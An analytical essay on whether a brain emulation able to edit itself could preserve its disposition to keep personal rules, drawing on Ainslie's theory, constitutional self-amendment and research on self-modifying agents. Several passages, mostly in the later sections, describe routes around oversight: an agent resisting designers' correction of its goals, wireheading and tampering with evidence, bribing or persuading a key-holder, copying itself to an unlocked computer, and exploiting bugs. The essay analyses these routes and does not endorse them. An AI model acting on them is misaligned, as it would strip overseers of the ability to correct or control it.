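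Once the log includes a smoker's cravings, she can look up on Sunday whether her will is strong, and she learns nothing more from what she did on Saturday. A smoker with a strong will then abstains on both days. She could also give in on an unusually hard day without later taking herself for weak, so she would have no reason to become compulsive. A weak-willed smoker loses her only reason to hold out on Saturday, so she gives in, reads the log on Sunday and doesn't try to abstain. Complete logs would therefore help people who turned out to have strong wills and hurt those who didn't.

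An editable memory does much more damage to a personal rule. A smoker who lapses on Saturday still wants to try to abstain on Sunday, so she deletes the lapse that evening. But on Sunday she knows that she would find a clean record whatever she had done. She is still only 50% sure of her will, so she smokes. Since trying on Saturday can't teach her anything, she smokes then too. Her rule fails before she has deleted anything, because she knows that she could delete a lapse.

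Some of the record might be missing from the start. Linssen and Koene point out that a scan could erase or distort memories if it misses some of a brain's connections.

Ainslie's theory doesn't depend on forgetting, so on his account a log would mainly make a person's forecasts more accurate. The worker's rule holds only if she thinks that taking the $500 would raise her chance of later lapses by more than about 15 percentage points. With years of records, she could estimate the increase from her behavior after past lapses. An estimate of 30 points would be good evidence for her rule, while an estimate of 5 would show that an exception was nearly harmless. In principle, researchers could use this difference to tell the two theories apart. If weak-willed emulations with complete logs of their cravings kept following personal rules, self-reputation could not be the reason.

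### Confidence she gave herself

The smoker could also edit her belief about her will. If she raised her confidence from 50% to the two-thirds she needs, her weekend would be worth 20.5 on average, more than with any record in the table.

Editing herself to be more confident that she will keep a rule works only if the emulation doesn't know about the edit, because confidence she has given herself is no evidence of a strong will. If a log recorded her edits, she would learn from it that she should ignore that confidence. Too much or too little confidence would also backfire, because Ainslie's worker has a reason to hold out only while she is unsure of her future choices.

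### What counts as smoking

A smoker can keep a rule only if she recognizes a breach of it. Suppose she edited her idea of smoking so that it no longer included e-cigarettes. She could then use them all day and still believe that she had never lapsed. Ainslie's theory requires a lapse to lower her forecast of her future conduct, but her forecast wouldn't change, and she wouldn't learn anything about her will. The edit would leave her craving, patience and memory unchanged.

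People do something similar, but more slowly, when they decide that a small glass doesn't count as drinking. They usually have to argue themselves into it, and they may remember the argument. An emulation could make the change in one step, with no argument to remember. A log would reveal the change if it recorded how much nicotine she took, but not if it recorded only what she called smoking.

Widening her idea of smoking would make the rule stricter. Counting e-cigarettes as smoking from the beginning would close a loophole, but counting nicotine gum as well would make the rule forbid something that might help her quit.

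### Seeing further ahead

Gandhi's fence holds only if he can see at least ten pills ahead. An edit that shortened his foresight from ten pills to nine could therefore remove the fence, even though his values and his memory of his oath would be unchanged.

An emulation might be able to foresee where gradual value change would lead, which no living person can do. *3. Uploading* notes that digital minds could copy themselves and run faster than biological ones. An emulated Gandhi could give the pills to a copy of himself, run it at high speed and watch where it stopped taking them. He would have to be willing to create a man who might end up wanting to kill, and the copy would have to take the pills without knowing it was being tested. Gandhi might also act differently from the copy because he would have seen what happened to it.

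Better foresight could also weaken a rule. Suppose an emulation ran a thousand copies of itself and found that none of them smoked again after one cigarette. Like Ainslie's smoker after the angel tells her she will never smoke again, whatever she does today, it would see no point in refusing the cigarette.

### The disposition to keep rules

Suppose the worker dislikes breaking a rule as much as she dislikes losing $40. Taking the $500 is worth only $23 more to her than waiting, so she would wait without making any forecast about later years. If she raised the $40 to $1,000, she would follow her rule of always waiting even if the employer offered her $1,400 today instead of $1,000 next year. That is the rule worship that Smart complained of, and it would make her keep bad rules as firmly as good ones. If she lowered the figure to $10, all her rules would become weaker at once, including any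 rule about which edits to allow, so protecting the disposition from such an edit is a separate problem.

It isn't clear that an editor could find a single setting for the disposition to keep rules. On Ainslie's account, a person keeps her rules because of how she discounts the future and what she expects of herself, so there might be nothing else to edit. For Holton, the disposition would be largely a habit of not reconsidering. For Adam Smith, it would be a reverence for rules learned from others' approval and disapproval, which probably involves many memories and feelings. If the disposition is distinct, an emulation could switch it off in a moment. If it is spread through the whole mind, it would be harder to switch off on purpose, but an edit meant to improve memory or mood could damage it by accident.

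## Could an emulation protect its own disposition to follow rules?

An emulation might adopt the rule "make no edit that would weaken my rules." But its disposition to follow rules is part of the same model as its moods and memories, so an edit could weaken that disposition too. The emulation could add a rule against editing the disposition, but it would keep the new rule only while the disposition lasted. It could also edit any further disposition it built to guard the first, and any it built to guard that one.

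Designers of self-improving programs face the same regress. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would serve its goals. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that some part of any such system must stay fixed, at least while the rest changes. If so, anyone who built a Gödel machine would have to choose between an endless series of checkers and a single checker that the machine is not allowed to change.

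The regress matters less than it seems to for any single edit, because the emulation decides whether to accept the edit while it still has its existing disposition. Someone who could choose to care less about keeping promises would make that choice while still caring about them, so she wouldn't need a second disposition to protect the first. An emulation therefore needs only one disposition, but that disposition has to be strong enough for it to refuse every edit that would weaken it, and the emulation has to recognize such edits.

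### A rule that covers itself

An emulation with a rule against editing its patience could drop the rule on Monday and edit its patience on Tuesday without breaking the rule on either day. A rule against editing "my patience or this rule" would forbid the first step. Some constitutions contain provisions that forbid certain amendments, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a provision also forbids its own repeal. Botelho (2019), in *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*, cites a count by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found such provisions in 212 of 742 past and present constitutions.

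The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law. It rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. It doesn't list itself among the things it protects. In the United States, Article V of the Constitution lets three-quarters of the states ratify an amendment, but no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Suber points out in *Omnipotence and Immutability* that nothing protects that clause itself from amendment. Thirty-eight states might therefore repeal the clause first and then take away Wyoming's senators without Wyoming's consent.

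Nobody has tested this in the United States, but Portugal has come close. Its 1976 constitution contained a long list of unamendable provisions, and in 1989 parliament changed or removed some of them. According to Botelho, politicians, scholars and judges raised no major objection. Some Portuguese lawyers defend repealing such provisions in two steps, first taking an item off the protected list and then amending whatever it had protected. Roznai replies that an unamendable clause, read in light of its purpose, must also protect itself, since it would otherwise be pointless. Most German lawyers read Article 79(3) this way.

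A rule that governs its own amendment raises a further puzzle, which the Danish jurist Alf Ross turned into an argument. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets it out step by step. Suppose the states use a three-quarters rule to replace that very rule with a two-thirds rule. Ross treated the change as a deduction:

- An amendment is valid if, and only if, three-quarters of the states ratify it.
- Three-quarters of the states have ratified the two-thirds rule.
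- Therefore the two-thirds rule is valid, and two-thirds of the states are now enough.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, so the deduction fails. The contradiction remains even if the two rules are never in force together, because the new rule gets all its authority from the old one. Ross concluded that an amendment rule can't change itself. He supposed that a higher, unwritten rule, which nobody can change, authorizes such changes. This amounts to choosing the single fixed checker.

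Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. Forty-seven of the fifty states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes as contradictory. If every law needed the authority of an earlier and higher law, no legal system could have started. In Suber's view, rules are law because citizens and officials accept them, and they can accept a contradictory change as easily as a consistent one. He therefore thinks that even a clause written to be unchangeable will stop being binding once people stop accepting it.

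An emulation on its own has no citizens or officials, so it accepts a rule only in the sense that it is disposed to follow it. Making the rule apply to itself stops the Monday-and-Tuesday trick but does not strengthen that disposition.

The worker with the January bonus shows how strong the disposition would have to be. Suppose she is an emulation with ten rules, plus an eleventh against editing away her dislike of breaking rules. Breaking any of the ten today would be worth $23 to her, as taking the $500 is, but she dislikes breaking a rule as much as losing $40, so she keeps them all. If she made the edit, breaking the eleventh rule would feel like losing $40 once, and she could then break the other ten for a gain of $230. If she thought only about today, she would make the edit. To prevent this, her dislike of breaking the eleventh rule would have to outweigh the combined gain from all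 the lapses the edit would allow.

She might also give up her disposition in small pieces. Suppose an employer wants her to be more flexible and pays her to reduce her dislike of breaking rules by a tenth at a time. He has to offer just over $40 for the first reduction, $36 for the next and about $32 for the one after that. After six reductions, she minds breaking a rule only as much as losing $21, and next January she takes the $500. This is like the case of Gandhi's pills, except that here the pills weaken the disposition that was supposed to make him keep his oath.

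An emulation gains little extra protection from two rules that each restrict changes to the other. Suber describes a see-saw method, in which lawmakers use one amendment procedure to change another and then use the changed one to alter the first. An emulation might need a friend's approval to shorten its waiting period for edits, and have to wait a month before replacing that friend. It waits a month, chooses a more indulgent friend, and gets approval to end the waiting period. It has followed both rules, and neither rule was used to change itself.

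The emulation also interprets its own rules. The Senate clause protects each state's equal vote, but the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* notes that an amendment could still change the number of senators per state, as long as every state had the same number. Suber's *Amendment by Interpretation* quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has "absolute authority to interpret" the laws is the real lawgiver, and adds that interpreters amend a rule whenever they find an implied exception in it.

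An emulation with a rule against edits would have to decide what counts as an edit. Learning also changes the connections in a brain, so the emulation can't count every change as one. It might still weaken its disposition to follow rules by breaking small promises every day, without using an editing tool.

The meaning of a protected value can also shift. In an example from *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, an AI that cares about human well-being gives a little more weight to brain chemistry and a little less to purpose and meaning. After many such changes, it gives everybody a drug that keeps them permanently euphoric, though it would still describe its goal as human well-being.

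### Judging every edit by present values

The worker gains from removing her dislike of breaking rules only if she ignores later years. If the edit is permanent, she will also take the quick money on the next two occasions, which costs her about $151 for each rule. With ten rules, she would lose about $1,510 to gain $230. Even without a rule against the edit, she can refuse it because of what she wants now, just as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill.

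In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this kind of reasoning is reliable. At every step, an agent in their model chooses both an action and the program or goals that will make its next choice. It can change itself in almost any way without penalty. They compared agents that differ in how they judge the future.

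| Agent | Does it expect an edit to change its later choices? | Whose values does it use to judge the future? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | makes no difference | those it will have then | rewrites its goals so that everything counts as success |
| Ignorant | no | its present ones | doesn't care whether it edits itself, so may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | yes | its present ones | makes only harmless edits |

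They illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it change its own goal, by typing a certain command, so that every position earns the highest score. A hedonistic program types the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because it sees that it would then play worse chess, and it currently cares about playing well. Someone who adjusts her brain toward permanent bliss because she will be glad of it afterwards reasons like the hedonistic program.

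Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent never modifies itself in a way that makes it act worse by its original values. It can still make useful edits, such as one that lets it reach the same decisions faster. But the proof assumes that the agent always picks the best available option, knows what each edit will do, and discounts the future at a constant rate.

The argument also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to the edit itself. This is false in Gandhi's case, because someone pays him to take the pills. But part of the conclusion still holds. If Gandhi foresees what all his successors will do, he will never start a series of pills that he now judges worse than taking none, because he can always refuse the first one.

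The proof doesn't cover edits to the evidence either. The realistic chess program won't change its goal, but it might tamper with the board so that it appears to be winning. An emulation could judge its edits by its present values and still make a mistake if it had altered the records it relied on.

A copy of a human mind wouldn't discount future rewards at a constant rate, so its preference between two options could change as they got closer. Suppose the worker could switch off her dislike of breaking rules for one day and knew that it would come back by itself. She would switch it off on the day of the bonus, because she would gain $230 without risking anything in later years. A year earlier she would have refused, because each lapse looked about $75 worse than waiting.

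Delaying edits helps here. If an edit took effect 40 days after she asked for it, any bonus it could affect would be at least 40 days away when she asked. At that distance, waiting is worth $451 to her and the quick money is worth $446, so she wouldn't ask. If the quick money were $600, the delay would need to be about seven months.

### Small mistakes that grow

A copy of a human mind would not always choose the best option either. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined whether the proof's conclusion still holds if the agent is slightly imperfect, and found that this depends heavily on the kind of imperfection. If the agent has slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience, but chooses perfectly given these flaws, the ability to edit itself does no additional harm. It keeps serving the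 same slightly wrong values and takes care to preserve them.

If the agent sometimes makes slightly worse choices than it could, the damage can grow exponentially. The largest possible loss at step t is

ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

ε is the most value the agent can lose through its choices, judged from the start, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. The maximum is everything the agent could have achieved from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the maximum is 10, and ε is 0.01.

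| Step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

The agent might replace itself with a successor that acts perfectly for 66 steps and then does only harm. A loss of 10 that far in the future counts for less than 0.01 today, so choosing this successor is within the agent's margin of error. But if the agent chose perfectly and its values were off by 0.01 at each step, it would never lose more than 0.2, however long it kept editing itself.

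These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict them for every imperfect agent. But a copied human would make this kind of mistake all the time. The worker's discounting follows a different curve, which shrinks distant losses less. Even so, a $120 loss in ten years feels to her like losing $10 today, so she might overlook it just as easily.

Knowing that it makes mistakes may not be enough to protect an emulation, since it would use the same faulty judgment to allow for them. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to change itself if it could assess its own errors more accurately than it assesses everything else.

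Edits that seem unrelated to rules are probably the hardest to judge. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* warns that a shift in one trait can cause shifts in others or make them more likely. An emulation that raised its dopamine might check only that its memory had improved and miss that it had become more impulsive, which would make it less careful about the next upgrade.

One reader of the post suggested that a self-improving AI should have a reason to edit only its model of the world, never its values. That might work for a program whose designers kept the two separate. They don't seem to be separate in the brain, so they wouldn't be in an emulation of it either.

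An emulation that judges every edit by its present values can protect its mistaken values as well as its good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goals, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to improve its values as it learned, it might edit itself to stop learning. By the same reasoning, an emulation of the preacher who warned in 1846 against freeing black Americans would refuse every edit that made him less prejudiced. Another reader of the post on Schelling shifts argued that some drift is a correction, as when a person changes one value because it conflicts with the rest.

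### The edit as a test case

Ainslie's theory helps most with the one-day switch. If the worker takes using the switch today as a sign that she will also use it in the next two Januaries, she stands to lose $1,510 for a gain of $230. An emulation that saw every edit to its disposition as a sign of what it would do with all its rules would have a strong reason never to make the first edit.

After an ordinary lapse, a person's old preference comes back. A smoker who gives in at a party can throw away the rest of the packet the next morning, and a worker whose dislike of breaking rules returns overnight can go back to following them. After a permanent edit, the emulation still remembers what it did but may not regret it, because the edit removed the disposition that would have made it mind.

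That difference matters even if such lapses are rare. Suppose a smoker gives in on one day in a thousand and returns to her rule each time. Over ten years she smokes on about four days. An emulation with the same chance each day of permanently editing away its disposition would have less than a 3% chance of still having it after ten years. If it ran a hundred times as fast as a human brain, it would live through those ten years in about five weeks.

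Self-prediction also doesn't cover edits made for other reasons. Like the runner kept indoors by a storm, an emulation that upgrades its memory for work has no reason to count the upgrade as a lapse, even if a side effect weakens its disposition to follow rules. Weakening the disposition by a tenth may not look like a lapse either, since the emulation still follows every rule right afterward.

An emulation could try making its edits temporary, much as a sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. It could save a copy of itself, make an edit and arrange for the saved version to return after a week. The restored emulation would read a record of the week and decide whether to make the edit permanent. It would decide with its old values, as a smoker does when reconsidering a lapse the next morning.

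Trying an edit for a week and then restoring the earlier version is a better test than imagining the edit's effects, but the restored emulation would remember nothing of that week, and the edited one would cease to exist. An edited emulation that liked the change would cancel the restoration if it could.

### A keeper outside the mind

Someone or something else would have to restore the saved copy. Unamendable clauses also depend on outsiders. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, Suber describes two parliaments that tried to get around self-protecting rules.

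The constitution of New South Wales required a referendum before parliament could abolish its upper house, and another before it could repeal that requirement. Parliament tried to abolish the upper house without a referendum, and the courts stopped it in 1931. South Africa's constitution of 1909 protected the voting rights of non-white men in the Cape. Changing that protection, or the clause that guarded it, took a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. When the government tried to change the protection with ordinary majorities, the country's highest court ruled against it in 1952.

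According to *Assessing Constitutional Amendment* (2025), top courts in many countries now review constitutional amendments and can strike them down. Such a court ends the regress because the politicians who want the change can't simply make the judges want it too. An emulation's friend could do the same by holding the password to its editing tools, because edits that weaken the emulation's dislike of breaking rules don't change the friend's judgment.

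South Africa also shows how such protection fails. After losing in court, the government enlarged the Senate with its own supporters to get the two-thirds majority it needed, then followed the procedure exactly to remove non-white voters from the common roll. An emulation that required two-thirds of its copies to approve an edit might likewise get around the rule by making more copies that favor the edit.

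The emulation could also persuade or bribe the friend, and it will have as long as it likes to prepare an argument. The friend may grow old, die or change his mind about what the emulation needs. An emulation that has improved its own intelligence may be able to persuade almost anyone, so the protection weakens as the edits become more powerful.

A hardware lock can't be bribed or persuaded, and it could block every direct change to the emulation's connections unless somebody supplied a key. If its designers froze only the disposition to follow rules, the emulation could get around it by making itself discount the future more steeply or by deleting its memory of lapses. Freezing every connection would stop the emulation from learning. It would probably be best to lock the editing tool, so that the emulation could change only through experience, as people do.

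Even then, the emulation might copy itself to a computer that has no lock. Tětek and colleagues also mention less direct routes, such as influencing the people who run the system or exploiting bugs in it.

An emulation could destroy the key and so permanently give up the power to release itself from its promises. Suber uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a ruler who can permanently limit their own power and one whose power always continues. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder thought mortals were freer than the gods because mortals could kill themselves. By that standard, an emulation that could lock itself out would be freer than one that couldn't, but only until it did so.

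Destroying the key would be a mistake if the emulation later had a good reason to change. If the brain scan had damaged it and made it compulsive, for example, so that it kept every rule whatever the harm, somebody would need to repair it. Constitutions often leave room for justified changes by making them difficult but not impossible, as the referendum requirement in New South Wales did. Germany allows a way around even Article 79(3), since under Article 146 the German people may adopt a new constitution.

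A saved copy of the original emulation could hold the key instead of a friend. It would have exactly the values that the lock was meant to protect, and the emulation could wake it whenever it wanted to make an edit. But the copy would know only what others told it about the years it had missed, and if the edited emulation did the telling, the copy would hear only one side. The copy might also refuse a change because it hadn't yet learned what was wrong with its own values.

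### When the answer is yes

An emulation could protect its disposition to follow rules without help if it foresaw the effects of every edit almost perfectly, including side effects, and if temptation didn't sway its judgment. It would also have to make almost no errors in choosing edits, since small errors can grow from one version to the next. A copy of a human brain would meet none of these conditions at first, and it would need to edit itself to come closer to meeting them.

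An emulation could meet the conditions more easily with help. It would have to arrange its protection before its first edit, while it still wanted to be protected. A lock would have to cover every direct change to its mind, so that nobody had to decide in advance which edits could affect the disposition. Someone else would hold the key, and the emulation could neither replace that person nor move to a computer without the lock. Each request would have to wait longer than the temptation behind it was likely to last. Before allowing an edit, the key-holder would get evidence of how an edited copy behaved from someone other than the emulation.

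The key-holder would also need to be free to approve changes that the original emulation had not foreseen, so the emulation's protection would depend partly on the judgment of another person, whose own values can drift.
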